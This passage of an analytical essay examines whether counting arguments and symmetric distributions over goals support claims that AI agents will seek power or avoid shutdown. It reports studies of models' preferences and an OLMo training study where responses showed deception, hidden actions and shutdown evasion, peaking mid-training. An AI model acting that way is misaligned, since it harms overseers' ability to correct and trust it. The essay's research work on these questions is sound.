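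*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, takes a position in between. It argues that counting provides some evidence, but less the further it is removed from how developers train systems. A commenter objected that friendly goals will be rare under almost any distribution unless someone builds very specific information into it. The author replied with a comparison to legs. Hardly any of the possible DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but natural selection has made legs common. The commenter may be right about most distributions, but training does build in specific information, so the remaining disagreement is about whether it is the right information.

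### Why Turner rejects his own interpretation

Turner has come to similar conclusions about his own work. He now considers the theorems practically irrelevant to aligning AI, and says that a mistaken view of reward led him to spend thousands of hours on them.

Turner thinks the mistake was to treat a reward function as a description of what an agent wants. In common training methods, the reward determines how strongly each action changes the network. If a network gets a high reward for fetching candy, training adjusts its parameters to make it more likely to fetch candy in similar circumstances. This process doesn't require the network to represent the reward or want it. A theorem about what is optimal for most reward functions therefore doesn't show what networks trained with those functions will do. Turner also points out that real networks don't follow optimal policies. *The Veto Variable*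 accepts his argument as a general caution about using results on optimal agents to draw conclusions about trained ones.

The later theorems avoid part of this criticism. Turner and Tadepalli's result doesn't require optimal behaviour. Krakovna and Kramar let the learned goal differ from the training reward, but they still assume that the agent learns a goal in the form of a reward function and pursues it optimally.

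Turner raises a further problem for any argument that counts functions. He thinks that predicting what training will produce requires knowing how much of the space of possible parameter settings leads to each kind of behaviour, and that nobody understands neural networks well enough to work that out. He rejects the use of counting arguments to show that networks will start scheming even if nobody trains them to pursue goals of their own. He still worries that people will build autonomous agents and give them large projects, and that states will misuse AI.

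### What models prefer when researchers ask

Researchers can now roughly measure the preferences of trained models. If each model's utilities were drawn independently from a symmetric distribution, the correlation between two models' utilities over 500 outcomes would average zero and rarely fall outside the range from -0.1 to 0.1.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, and they presented each pair in both orders. Because answers varied, they gave each outcome *x* an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and fitted these numbers to the choices using the formula

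P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers a first outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Answering at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples. The utilities of different models also became more alike as the models grew, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is because developers train them on overlapping text.

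The lack of cycles in the models' preferences is no evidence against symmetry, because every draw from a symmetric distribution is a utility function, and preferences that follow a utility function have no cycles. The agreement between models is more informative, since it shows that their utilities are not independent draws. But models that learned from much the same text may amount to little more than one draw repeated with variations, and a symmetric distribution could in principle have produced the values they share.

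A better test of symmetry compares the utilities with a property of the outcomes that researchers define without looking at the models' answers. Mazeika and colleagues scored the outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. If a symmetric distribution had produced the utilities, we would expect no correlation with these scores. But the models' utilities had a moderate positive correlation with non-coercive power. For coercive power, the correlation tended to be strongly negative in larger models, although some capable models were exceptions. Safety training is an obvious possible cause, but the experiment does not isolate its effect.

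The positive correlation is harder to interpret, because the survey does not separate final goals from means. Mazeika and colleagues also gave models 20 small problems in which a starting state leads to a good or bad ending with given probabilities. Larger models' ratings of the starting states were more consistent with the likely endings. So a model might rate power highly because of what power leads to, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. This fits Gallow's finding that random agents tend to preserve their desires, but Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that current models resist changes to their values.

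### Chosen tasks, changing contexts

Most of those answers were only statements of preference. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between questions of ten types and between job tasks from nine sectors of the economy, then start work on what they chose. The median correlation between two models' rankings was about 0.79 for types of question and 0.5 to 0.6 for sectors, although a few pairs of models had unrelated or slightly opposite preferences about sectors. Independent random rankings would have a median correlation close to zero.

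Some of the shared preferences are what one would expect from training, such as a preference for questions where the model can be very helpful and an aversion to harmful ones. Others are surprising, such as a strong aversion to questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. Models were also more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task than of a creative one, although developers often reward them for doing tedious work. They disliked real estate tasks too, and Wang and colleagues could find no obvious reason for this in training. So the preferences are far from random, but someone who knew only what the developers had rewarded would not have predicted many of them.

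It is also unclear whether a model has one utility function. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 50 outcomes in different contexts, such as while writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The models' broad ordering of kinds of outcome stayed the same, but the rates at which they would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model treated ten lives in one region as equal to one life in another, a change of that size would turn the ten into about four or 25. An agent's choices between lotteries depend on these rates as well as on the order of the outcomes, so a model whose rates change with the context does not behave like an agent with fixed utilities.

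A model may also fail to act on the preferences it reports. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models in four subject areas. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing, but the study found a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. Measured preferences are therefore only indirect evidence about the goals that the theorems describe, which are utilities that determine what an agent does.

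### How one model changed during training

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, October 2026) examined the behaviour of OLMo-3-7B-Think over the course of its training. The developers of this small open model released copies from many stages of training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to produce answers like those preferred in comparisons. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it received rewards for answers that a program could check, for instance in mathematics and coding.

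The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 tasks. In one task, the model manages a team that has fallen behind and must report to a boss who may replace it. A second AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed behaviour such as deception, hiding unwanted actions or evading shutdown.

| Stage of training | Responses judged to show such behaviour |
|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 25.0% |
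| After learning from comparisons | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Between the first stage and the last, the behaviour disappeared from 13 tasks and appeared in three others. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4% over the same stages. For the fall in the smaller model, the paper gives a p-value of 0.015 in the abstract and 0.009 in the main text for the same test, but both suggest that the fall was not just chance.

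The peak is less certain than the fall. When Alparslan and colleagues had another model judge the same responses, its judgments matched GPT-4o's on 88% of the final model's responses but only 55% of those from step 200. They also limited responses to 1,024 tokens (word fragments). If the model's reasoning grew longer later in training, the limit may have cut off some responses before they reached a plan.

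The study sets the model's goals in the tasks instead of sampling them. The tasks were the same at every stage, so the changes must come from training. The peak rate was almost four times the final rate, and counting possible goals would not have predicted the rise or the fall. But the study measures what the model writes in response to invented scenarios. Alparslan and colleagues acknowledge that later training may have made the model less inclined to deceive, or only less likely to express deceptive reasoning.

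## Whether ignorance justifies a symmetric distribution

Evidence about training is less of a problem for symmetry if the distribution describes a predictor's uncertainty about the agent instead of the agent itself. Tarsney uses a symmetric distribution to represent ignorance of an agent's final goals, and Gallow likewise treats unknown desires as a random sample of all possible desires. Whether ignorance justifies a symmetric distribution is an old question in probability theory.

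### The principle of indifference

Pierre-Simon Laplace defined the probability of an event as the number of cases in which it happens divided by the total number of equally possible cases. He called cases equally possible if we are equally uncertain about them. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes named the underlying rule the principle of indifference. Odegard (2010) says in *Ignorance and Equiprobability* that Keynes used the name for three different principles. In one of them, alternatives have equal probability if there is "no known reason" to assert one instead of another.

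Suppose we have no reason to think that an agent likes any one of candy, chocolate and a hug more than the others. By this principle, each has a probability of 1/3 of being the agent's favourite. So if the agent can either take candy now or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug, the probability that it waits is 2/3.

Symmetry is a stronger condition because it applies to the whole utility function, not just the favourite. It doesn't follow from having no reason to think that the agent values one outcome more than another. Suppose we believe that an agent that likes one kind of sweet probably likes the other. We give a probability of 1/2 to its ranking candy and chocolate both above a hug, and 1/2 to its ranking both below. In each case, the agent is equally likely to prefer either sweet to the other. Then for any two of the three outcomes, the agent is equally likely to prefer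 either one. But its favourite is a hug with probability 1/2 and candy with probability only 1/4, so it waits with probability 3/4.

### Jaynes's argument from relabelling

The physicist E. T. Jaynes had a way to get from ignorance to full symmetry. He required that if two problems look the same to a reasoner, the reasoner should give them the same probabilities. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, explains how Jaynes used this to derive the principle of indifference for a finite list of possibilities. The same reasoning works for utility functions:

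1. Write down everything we know about the agent's goals.
2. Exchange two outcomes, such as candy and chocolate, wherever they appear. If nothing we know distinguishes them, we have the same information as before.
3. The same information calls for the same probabilities, so the exchange leaves our probabilities unchanged.
4. Any permutation is a series of such exchanges, so every permutation leaves our probabilities unchanged.

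A distribution P is symmetric if P(S) = P(πS) for every set S of utility functions and every permutation π, where πS is the set we get by applying π to each function in S.

The argument is valid, but the second step requires more ignorance than we usually have. We believe that an agent that likes candy probably likes chocolate. If we exchange chocolate and a hug, this becomes the belief that an agent that likes candy probably likes hugs, which we don't hold. So the argument applies to someone who can tell the outcomes apart only by their names. Anyone who knows what candy and chocolate are may have beliefs that violate symmetry, even without knowing anything about the particular agent. A defender could reply that we learned to group sweets together from humans and other animals, and that an alien agent might not.

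Jaynes also acknowledged in 1973 that if a problem leaves enough unspecified, no solution has all the symmetries that its description suggests. In a simple example from Norton, we know only that a number *x* lies between 0 and 1. The numbers 1 − *x* and 1 − √(2*x* − *x*²) also lie between 0 and 1, and each is related to *x* in exactly the way that *x* is related to it. If we are equally ignorant about all three, each should have the same probability of being below 0.2. But 1 − *x* is below 0.2 when *x* is above 0.8, and 1 − √(2*x* − *x*²) is below 0.2 when *x* is above 0.4. These probabilities can be equal only if *x* has no chance of lying between 0.4 and 0.8. Replacing 0.2 with other limits rules out the remaining intervals in the same way, so no probability distribution satisfies all the requirements.

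Tarsney avoids this contradiction because his symmetry condition concerns only which outcome gets which utility, and places no such requirement on the utilities themselves. Treating the two differently is reasonable because a utility of 0.4 has a definite meaning for an agent's choices between lotteries, and 1 − √(2*x* − *x*²) is not another way of expressing a utility of *x*. But this reason comes from knowing what utilities are, not from ignorance. The argument also needs a fixed list of outcomes, since dividing the possibilities differently can change the probabilities.

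### Balanced evidence and missing evidence

We can have the same information about every outcome whether we know a lot or nothing at all. De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry*, illustrate the difference with two bets on a coin. In the first, we know that the coin and the way of tossing it are perfectly symmetrical. In the second, the coin might be fair, heavily loaded or have two heads, and we have no idea which. Exchanging heads and tails leaves our information unchanged in both cases, so if we must give heads a single probability, it has to be 1/2 each time.

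De Cooman and Miranda think this hides an important difference. We have a reason to be indifferent between a bet on heads and the same bet on tails when we know the coin is symmetrical, but with the unknown coin we merely lack a reason to prefer either bet, which they call being undecided. They note that Keynes suggested limiting his principle to cases where there is a good reason for indifference, such as evidence that a coin is symmetrical. In *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) calls being able to treat a proposition as a risk, with a definite probability, a "cognitive achievement". He objects that traditional indifference principles make this achievement trivial.

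If we knew that someone had written a list of utilities and assigned them to outcomes by drawing lots, an agent's goals would be like the symmetrical coin, and a symmetric distribution would describe a known process. Jaynes's argument leads to a symmetric distribution even if we know nothing about where the goals came from.

People who use single probabilities can represent the difference, because it affects what they learn from new evidence. Suppose a developer makes many agents, and 90% of them have the same favourite, but we don't know whether it is candy, chocolate or a hug. The other 10% are split equally between the remaining two outcomes. If we think each outcome is equally likely to be the common favourite, a given agent has a probability of 1/3 of liking candy best. But if the first agent we observe takes candy, the probability that the next one will too rises to 81.5%. If the developer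 had instead picked each agent's favourite separately at random, with equal chances, the probability would have stayed at 1/3. So a single probability can be a reasonable starting point even under ignorance, but one observation may change it a lot.

Bruno de Finetti, who introduced the concept of exchangeability, did not derive it from ignorance. He regarded probabilities as a person's own opinions, which must be consistent with one another but are not fully determined by evidence. Someone considers a series of coin tosses exchangeable if they think the order of the results carries no information, so that two heads followed by a tail is as probable as a tail followed by two heads. People usually make this judgement because they think the tosses are alike in every way that matters, and they would withdraw it if they learned that someone had switched coins halfway through.

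If we call an agent's utilities exchangeable, we judge that knowing which outcome a utility belongs to tells us nothing about how high it is. De Finetti's theory permits this judgement but doesn't require it. His theorem about finite exchangeable series implies that if we make the judgement, we treat the utilities like numbered balls drawn from an urn without replacement. We may be unsure which numbers are in the urn, but we think every order of drawing them is equally likely. This is the earlier result that every symmetric distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions over orbits.

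### Ignorance as something other than a probability

Norton considers the principle of indifference and Jaynes's relabelling argument so plausible that they are nearly platitudes. He thinks they lead to contradictions only when people also assume that a state of ignorance must be a probability distribution. He proposes instead that a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in every claim that logic alone doesn't settle.

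One of Norton's arguments involves a coded message about two possible events, "land" and "sea". There are two code books, and each number stands for a claim in one and the negation of that claim in the other. For example, 6 means "sea" in one and "not sea" in the other. Before the message arrives, we decide how strongly to believe the claim that each number stands for. Then we find out that we had the wrong book. If we know nothing about the events, he argues, changing books makes no difference, so we must believe each claim exactly as strongly as its negation.

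By this reasoning, someone completely ignorant of an agent's goals believes that candy is its favourite exactly as strongly as they believe that candy isn't. The same holds for chocolate and for a hug. These beliefs can't be probabilities, since each outcome would need a probability of 1/2 of being the favourite, and the three would add up to 3/2. This person also can't predict that the agent will probably wait. Leaving ties aside, the agent waits exactly when candy isn't its favourite, so their belief that it will wait is no stronger than their belief that it will take the candy.

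One could reply that a claim and its negation are not always equally well supported. If we know that exactly one of three outcomes is the favourite, then candy is not the favourite in two of the three possibilities. Norton would answer that this count depends on how we have divided the possibilities, and that a completely ignorant person has no reason to prefer one division. But he accepts that the ignorant state he proposes resists Bayesian updating, the standard way of revising probabilities in the light of evidence. This is a serious drawback, because although the state may describe complete ignorance well, it gives us no obvious way to start learning about an agent.

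### Sets of distributions

A less radical proposal keeps probability but represents a person's beliefs with a set of distributions instead of a single one. A person who knows little rules out only the distributions that conflict with the evidence, so complete ignorance is represented by the set of all distributions. Stewart (2021), in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, names the philosopher James Joyce among the proposal's many supporters.

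In this approach, a set of priors can be symmetric even if none of its members is. The three versions of the earlier prior, in which candy, chocolate or a hug has a 90% chance of being the favourite, form such a set. Permuting the outcomes only rearranges the three versions, so the set stays the same. If we add all their weighted averages, the set becomes infinite but gains only one symmetric member, the equally weighted average.

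De Cooman and Miranda call this weak invariance and use it to represent symmetric beliefs. Strong invariance, in which every member of the set is symmetric, represents the belief that the thing itself is symmetric. Our beliefs would be weakly invariant for the unknown coin and strongly invariant for the coin we know is symmetric.

A weakly invariant set may not settle whether the agent will probably wait. The probability of waiting ranges from 10% to 95% in the set with the averages and from 0% to 100% in the set of all distributions.

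What we should do with such a range depends on the decision rule. Suppose we can bet a euro at even odds that the agent will wait. Under the distribution that favours candy, we expect to lose 80 cents, but under each of the other two original distributions, we expect to gain 90. Under Γ-maximin, a cautious rule that selects the option with the highest minimum expected gain, we should decline. A rule proposed by Isaac Levi allows any choice that is best under at least one distribution in the set, so we may accept or decline. Someone with a symmetric distribution and no ties would expect to gain about 33 cents and should accept.

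Tarsney also requires his results to hold for many distributions, but each of them is symmetric, so his set is strongly invariant. The distributions can differ in how strong the agent's preferences are, but they all make candy and chocolate equally likely to be its favourite.

That is a problem for his appeal to ignorance. He did not assume independence or uniformity, and by the same standard, someone who represents ignorance with a set of distributions would refuse to assume that every distribution in the set is symmetric. Having no reason to favour any outcome justifies weak invariance, but strong invariance requires some reason to think that the agent's goals don't depend on which outcome is which.

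### White's defence of single probabilities

Roger White defends single probabilities and thinks that if our evidence doesn't favour either of two propositions, we should give them equal probability. One of his arguments against using sets of probabilities involves a painted coin, and we can adapt it to an agent's preferences. Suppose we have no idea whether an agent prefers candy to chocolate. Someone who knows the answer paints over the markings on a fair coin, then writes the name of the preferred sweet on the heads side and the other on the tails side. The coin lands with "candy" facing up.

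Before the toss, we were sure that heads had probability 1/2. Now that we see "candy", we know that the coin landed heads if and only if the agent prefers candy. Under a distribution that gives this preference probability *x*, the coin shows "candy" with probability *x*/2 + (1 − *x*)/2 = 1/2, and it both shows "candy" and lands heads with probability *x*/2. The probability of heads given "candy" is therefore *x*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the standard rule, which is to update each distribution in a set separately. If *x* ranged from 0 to 1 in our set, the probability of heads now ranges from 0 to 1 as well.

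White finds it absurd that seeing the word "candy" could undo a well-founded belief about a fair coin. If we had given the preference a probability of 1/2 from the start, the probability of heads would have stayed at 1/2. Joyce accepts the wide range, because seeing the word ties the result of the toss to a question we are ignorant about.

Stewart discusses a related difficulty. A person who starts with the set of all distributions can't learn, because even after a thousand agents have taken candy, the set still contains distributions under which the next agent will almost certainly wait. So this form of complete ignorance is as hard to escape as the state Norton describes. These difficulties are reasons to want a single distribution, but they don't show that it should be symmetric. A person with one asymmetric distribution can also learn from evidence and avoid the wide range in the coin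 case.

### Lerner's argument for equal incomes

Economists had a dispute of the same form in the 1940s. In *The Economics of Control* (1944), Abba Lerner asked how a government should divide a fixed total income to maximise total satisfaction. He assumed that an extra unit of income adds less to a person's satisfaction the more they already have. If the government knows who enjoys income most, it should give those people more. Lerner thought it could not know this, so he argued that it should divide the income equally. Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, called the proof "interesting and elegant".

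Suppose two people share an income of 50. One gets a utility of 3√*x* from an income of *x*, and the other gets √*x*, but we don't know who is who. An equal division gives each of them 25, for a total utility of 15 + 5 = 20. If we instead give one person 49 and the other 1, the total is 21 + 1 = 22 if the larger share goes to the person who enjoys income more, and 7 + 3 = 10 if it goes to the other. The unequal division therefore either raises the total by 2 or lowers it by 10, and with even odds its average total is 16.

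Lerner matched a known list of utility functions to people at random, just as a symmetric distribution matches a list of utilities to outcomes at random. His conclusion that exactly equal division is best holds only when each person is equally likely to be the one who enjoys income more. If the first person's chance is 60%, the best division gives them about 30 and the other about 20. Stewart reports that the economist I. M. D. Little objected that from complete ignorance "nothing but complete ignorance can follow".

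Milton Friedman also objected to the appeal to ignorance, but found a way to do without it. In *Lerner on the Economics of Control* (1947), he assumed instead that unequal incomes are statistically independent of people's capacity to enjoy them. Suppose half of a large population has the utility function 3√*x* and the other half has √*x*. In each group, half the people have an income of 49 and half have 1. The average utility is 12 in the first group and 4 in the second. Giving everyone 25 raises these averages to 15 and 5.

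This calculation depends on a fact about the population, not on what the government knows, and that fact could be different. If everyone with the greater capacity had an income of 49 and everyone else had 1, the averages would be 21 and 1, and equal incomes would lower the total.

Friedman also objected that Lerner's case for equality would fail if someone found a way to measure people's capacity for enjoyment. He imagined discovering that a hundred Americans were such efficient "pleasure machines" that maximising total satisfaction would require giving each of them ten thousand times the income of the next most efficient person, and asked whether Lerner would accept that division. The example counts against maximising satisfaction as a goal, but it also illustrates how new information can reverse a conclusion that rests on ignorance.

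Amartya Sen generalised Lerner's theorem in *On Ignorance and Equal Distribution* (1973) and gave a version without probabilities, which assumes only that anyone might have any of the utility functions. Stewart explains that an equal division then maximises the lowest possible total utility. In the example with two people, equality guarantees a total of 20, and any other division could produce less.

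But maximising the worst case can be extremely cautious. In an example from Stewart, one option pays one millionth in all of 100 possible states, while another pays a ten-millionth in one state and 10⁶⁰ in each of the other 99. The rule selects the first option. Stewart also replaces Lerner's even odds with the set of all distributions, and finds that the case for equality then depends on the decision rule. In the example with two people, Γ-maximin still selects an equal division, but Levi's rule permits any division that gives each person between 5 and 45.

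Sen's approach is of limited help in predicting what an agent will do. It gives a government a reason to choose equality but doesn't show that equality probably produces the highest total. Similarly, a cautious person might prepare for an agent that seeks power without any reason to think most agents would seek it.

### What a defender of symmetry must add

Friedman's solution suggests one way to defend symmetry, which is to add the factual claim that the process that gives agents their goals assigns utilities to outcomes without regard to what the outcomes are. If this claim is true, a symmetric distribution is correct for the same reason that even odds are correct for a fair coin. Evidence about training can count for or against the claim.

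Alternatively, a defender could add a rule of reasoning, White's principle that equal evidence requires equal probabilities. They could then argue that nothing we know, including any beliefs about which outcomes are alike, distinguishes the outcomes. Together with a fixed list of outcomes, this is enough for Jaynes's argument. It gives a reasonable probability for a single agent, but not necessarily a forecast of how many agents will behave in a certain way.

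Suppose we observe 100 agents from the developer whose agents mostly share an unknown favourite. We give each agent a 2/3 probability of waiting, but the number that wait will almost certainly not be close to 67. About 10 will wait if the common favourite is candy, and about 95 will if it is chocolate or a hug.

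## How the description of outcomes changes the result

A permutation moves utilities between the items on a list, so a distribution can be symmetric only relative to a list of outcomes. Jaynes's argument and Tarsney's definition both start from a given list. Suppose an agent can take candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. The list has three outcomes, and a symmetric distribution makes the agent wait with probability 2/3. But suppose the candy has always come in four flavours, and the agent can pick which one it takes. If we list the flavours separately, four of the six outcomes are candy, and a symmetric distribution makes the agent wait with probability 1/3.

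### The cube factory

This is a case of the partition problem, an old difficulty for the principle of indifference. In *Simplicity and indifference*, Schwarz retells a well-known example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and therefore volumes of up to 8 cm³. If equal ranges of length are equally probable, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm is 1/2. But a cube with a side of at most 1 cm has a volume of at most 1 cm³, so if equal ranges of volume are equally probable, the probability is 1/8.

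Always using the finest division available does not solve the problem. For two tossed coins, it correctly gives four equally probable results instead of three (no heads, one head and two heads). But as Norton points out in *Problems for Probability*, that answer is right because we know that the tosses are fair and independent. If we know only that two coins are on display, they might belong to a collector who wants to show both sides. A continuous quantity such as length has no finest division.

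Norton also has an example with finitely many possibilities. Someone has picked one of 13 squares, arranged in a diamond with rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1. If the five rows are equally probable, the top and bottom squares each have probability 1/5, because each is alone in its row. Both squares are in the middle column, so that column has a probability of at least 2/5. But if the five columns are equally probable, the middle column has a probability of 1/5. Giving each square 1/13 is consistent, but it makes neither the rows nor the columns equally probable.

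### One kind of shutdown or ninety

Suppose an agent can bring about any of ten outcomes for certain, and one of them is its own shutdown. Under any symmetric distribution without ties, shutdown is best with probability 1/10. Suppose instead that shutdown counts as 90 outcomes, one for each minute in which it could happen. If the distribution is symmetric over the new list of 99 outcomes, some kind of shutdown is best with probability 90/99, or about 91%.

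The result also reverses under Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about copies. On the first list, the survival outcomes contain nine copies of shutdown, so surviving is at least as good as shutdown for at least 9/10 of every orbit. On the second list, the shutdown outcomes contain ten copies of the set of survival outcomes, so shutdown is at least as good as surviving for at least 10/11 of every orbit.

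More generally, if we divide shutdown into *m* outcomes and each of the other nine into *k*, some kind of shutdown is best with probability *m*/(*m* + 9*k*). By choosing *m* and *k*, we can get any fraction between 0 and 1. The probability changes only if we divide the outcomes unevenly. For example, if we also record whether the agent leaves a lamp on, each of the original ten outcomes becomes two. Shutdown then accounts for two of the 20, so its probability is still 1/10.

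These figures assume that the agent can choose the minute. If the minute is instead chosen at random, with equal probabilities, the value of shutdown is the average of 90 utilities. If these utilities are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/90, by Gallow's formula for lotteries. For utilities uniform between 0 and 1, the utility of each of the nine other outcomes has a standard deviation of about 0.29, while the value of shutdown has one of about 0.03. The value of shutdown is therefore nearly always close to 0.5, so it rarely exceeds the utilities of all nine other outcomes.

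| Description of shutdown | Probability that shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| One outcome | 10% |
| 90 outcomes, and the agent chooses | 91% |
| 90 outcomes, and chance chooses | 0.2% |

A distribution that is symmetric over fine-grained outcomes is generally not symmetric over groups of different sizes. Correlation between the outcomes' utilities doesn't remove the difference. If every pair has correlation ρ, the average utility of 90 outcomes has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/90, which is smaller than the variance σ² of a single outcome unless ρ is 1. If ρ is 1, the agent values every outcome equally and has no preferences. The distribution is symmetric over groups of equal size, because exchanging two whole groups is itself a permutation of the fine-grained outcomes. When groups differ in size, someone who says that ignorance requires symmetry has to say which level of description the symmetry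 applies to.

### Dreamland

Thorstad uses a similar change of description against Turner and colleagues. In their example, an agent can shut down permanently or enter one of two rooms. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave, though it can move from any state to any other in one step. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem about keeping options open then implies that entering Dreamland is better than entering a given room for at least as many permutations as not.

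Thorstad considers two replies that Turner and colleagues could make, and sees a problem with each. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, developers could easily remove the threat they describe by telling agents about Dreamland. Alternatively, they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If a large network of states is no more attractive than a single shutdown state, we can't conclude much about shutdown from the model representing it as one state.

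The first response solves less than it seems to. Dreamland would attract most agents only if their utilities were drawn at random, with each way of counting sheep treated as a separate outcome, and building more dream states doesn't give an agent such utilities. The second response is also less damaging to a defender than Thorstad suggests. A defender could count only outcomes that differ in ways agents tend to care about, and say that Dreamland contains about one, shutdown is one, and the world outside contains many. Survival would still be the likely choice. But this conclusion depends on a judgement about what agents care about, which we can't infer from the states and the connections between them.

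### Utilities over whole histories

Descriptions of outcomes can also differ in how much of what happened along the way they include. Turner found that including more can make the tendency to survive much stronger or remove it.

Suppose an agent presses button A or button B at each of three steps. After each press, a light shows red for A or green for B. But if the first press is A, the light goes out and stays off whatever the agent presses afterwards. This resembles Turner's model of death, in which an agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. The table shows how often pressing A first is best under a symmetric distribution without ties.

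| What an outcome records | Outcomes after A | Outcomes after B | Probability that A is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last state of the light | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Every state of the light | 1 | 4 | 1/5 |
| Every state of the light and every press | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

With 50 steps instead of three, the probabilities in the first and last rows stay the same, but the probability in the middle row falls to about one in 563 trillion. In Turner's own, more extreme example, an agent flips one pixel of a 100 × 100 image at each of 50 steps, and one of the possible first flips ends its control. Only one sequence of images is possible after that flip, compared with 10¹⁹⁶ after any other first flip.

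The last row of the table illustrates a general result about action-observation histories, which record everything an agent does and sees. In a deterministic environment, where the agent's actions determine what happens, each possible sequence of actions produces one history. If the same number of actions is available at every step, the same number of histories begin with each first action. We can therefore pair each history that begins with A with one that begins with B and swap their utilities. This turns every utility function that favours A into one that favours B, and vice versa, so every orbit has as many members that favour A as favour B. Turner compares the behaviour of agents with such utility functions to random twitching.

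Chance can even make death the more likely choice. Suppose there are only two steps, and after a first press of B the second light is red or green at random, whichever button the agent presses. An agent that starts with A can then choose between two histories and be sure of getting the one it chooses, while an agent that starts with B can choose only between two lotteries. If the utilities of the histories are independent and normally distributed, with the same mean and variance, A is best about 56% of the time. In grand-world decisions, Gallow found the same tendency to favour acts that leave less to chance.

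Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a related doubt in a discussion with Turner. He imagined a simple program that takes a substantial share of its actions at random. Its behaviour will eventually conflict with any simple utility function, so the program could only count as maximising an extremely complex one. Such a function always exists if utilities can depend on whole histories. For example, one function assigns 1 to the history the program actually produces and 0 to every other. The set of all utility functions over histories therefore includes functions for every kind of aimless behaviour, as well as for behaviour that looks purposeful.

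Turner agreed that random utilities over whole histories might not lead agents to seek power, but argued that most reward functions would. A reward function usually scores each observation and adds up the scores, so it can't single out an arbitrary sequence of actions. In the game with 50 steps, suppose that red, green and darkness have independent rewards, each uniform between 0 and 1. Pressing A first is then best about 34% of the time. This gives a modest tendency to keep the light working, but it depends on a restriction on the agent's goals that symmetry doesn't provide. Ngo replied that training an already intelligent agent on a random reward function might well produce the behavior Turner expected, but that a new neural network trained on one would probably get stuck before it had any long-term goals.

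### Looking for the list in physics or causes

If the choice of list matters so much, a defender of symmetry needs a reason to prefer one. In the cube factory, that reason could come from how the machines work. If a worker sets the side length with a dial, it is a reasonable guess that equal ranges of length are equally likely. If the machine measures out metal by volume, it is more reasonable to guess that equal ranges of volume are equally likely.

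For an agent, the corresponding cause is the process that gives it goals. Developers usually reward a few features, such as points scored or items collected, rather than assigning a separate reward to every state. Turner has studied goals of this kind, in which permutations exchange the weights of features instead of the rewards of states. All states with the same features then count once, so adding more ways to count sheep makes no difference. This reply assumes that the agent's utilities depend only on the chosen features. Evidence about how developers specify rewards and what agents learn from them could support a particular list of features, but someone with that evidence is no longer ignorant of the agent's goals.

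A complete physical description of outcomes leads to strange assumptions, although it might seem less arbitrary. The atoms of a computer can be in an enormous number of arrangements whether it is on or off. Symmetry over arrangements implies that the agent is as likely to have a strong preference between two worlds that differ by one atom as between two that differ in whether humans exist. No agent could select an exact arrangement, so every plan would lead to a lottery over a vast number of them. Tarsney notes that absolute power is arguably impossible if we divide outcomes finely enough.

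### Outcomes that the agent can tell apart

Turner defends a different answer in *MDPs are not subjective*, a short essay about the Markov decision processes that he and his colleagues used. He now thinks that the agent's design determines the states. Developers define them by deciding what the agent receives as input and which actions it can take, provided that what the agent sees next depends only on its current input and action. Turner had previously agreed with several people who told him that the power-seeking theorems depend on arbitrary modelling choices. On that view, a state that looks like a single dead end might really be a million states that merely seem similar to us.

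In Pac-Man, the states might be the possible game screens. Turner considers the suggestion that being caught by the red ghost leads to 5 googolplex different final states, where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. This is a false claim about how the developers encoded the game. If it were true, we could in theory write reward functions that distinguish all of these states, and optimal policies would tend to send Pac-Man straight into the ghost.

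This is a good answer to the objection that we can describe the states however we like. It doesn't show that a symmetric distribution over them is a good model of an agent's goals, because an agent can tell outcomes apart without caring about the difference. A camera that takes black-and-white images of 100 × 100 pixels can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different images, most of which look like static. The agent in Dreamland can also tell its dream states apart.

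The input might also include a record of the agent's actions. Turner quotes an objection about a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, no two paths lead to the same state, and with IID rewards every state gives the student equal power. By Turner's argument, this is the correct list of states if the student's input really includes the blog. It then no longer follows that the student will keep options open, even though the blog affects nothing else.

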